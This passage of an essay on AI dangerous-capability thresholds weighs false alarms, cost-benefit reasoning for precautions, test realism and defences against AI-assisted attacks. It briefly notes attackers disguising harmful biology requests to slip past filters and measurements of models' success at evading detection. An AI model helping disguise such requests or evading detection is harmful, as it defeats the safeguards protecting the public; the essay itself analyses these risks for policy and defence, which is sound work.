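Opponents reply that low success rates produce false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks 20 dangerous tasks with 1,000 attempts each, and an automatic judge wrongly accepts one failure in 10,000. On average there will be two false successes, with an 86% chance of at least one. A person can easily catch these by reading the transcripts. It is harder to know whether a genuine success rate of 0.1% will keep rising, because many benchmark scores don't follow smooth trends, and an ability could stall well below a dangerous level.

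False alarms are also a problem if they lead to heavy restrictions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. In biology, a filter can block valuable work because dangerous and ordinary requests often look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. It also notes that sophisticated attackers exploit this resemblance to disguise what they are doing.

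The best answer to this objection is to match the response to the evidence. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the probability that the alarm is real. If that probability is 10% and the precaution would prevent $50 million in damage, it is worth up to $5 million. More testing, warnings to defenders and early work on safeguards are inexpensive enough to begin even when a model rarely succeeds at harmful tasks. Withholding a model from everyone usually needs much stronger evidence, unless a single success could be catastrophic.

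Opponents also argue that tests overstate real harm, since a real network may have defenders that AISI's ranges lack. A real attacker's success rate might be a hundredth of the measured one. That would be a strong argument against panic today, but newer models would close the gap in two generations if success rates rise tenfold per generation, or in one if they rise a hundredfold. Tests can also understate what attackers will achieve, for instance when attackers have larger budgets or better tools than the testers gave the model.

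The most persuasive objection is that defences matter more than the exact success rate. If defenders stop a share s of the attacks that would otherwise work, then

expected successes = attackers × attempts per attacker × p × (1 − s)

Defences that stop 90% of attacks cancel a tenfold rise in p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and defences that stop 99% cancel a hundredfold rise. Because p can't exceed 100%, a model that already succeeds 1% of the time can improve at most a hundredfold, so stopping 99% of attacks would offset all its remaining improvement. OpenAI argues on similar grounds that governments and developers should use a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, to find and fix weaknesses before the same tools become widely available to attackers. Too strict a threshold could keep those tools from defenders. OpenAI tried to avoid this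 with Astra by planning to open advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and then to more defenders.

Supporters of early thresholds can accept all of this and still reply that defences take time to build, so defenders need an early threshold to know when to start. The calculation also assumes that better models don't get better at avoiding the defences. Irregular's results are mildly reassuring here, since success at evading detection barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But more attackers and more attempts can still increase the total after p has stopped rising. Stopping 99% of attacks may also not be enough to prevent a catastrophe, because the one that gets through could do more damage than all the others would have done.
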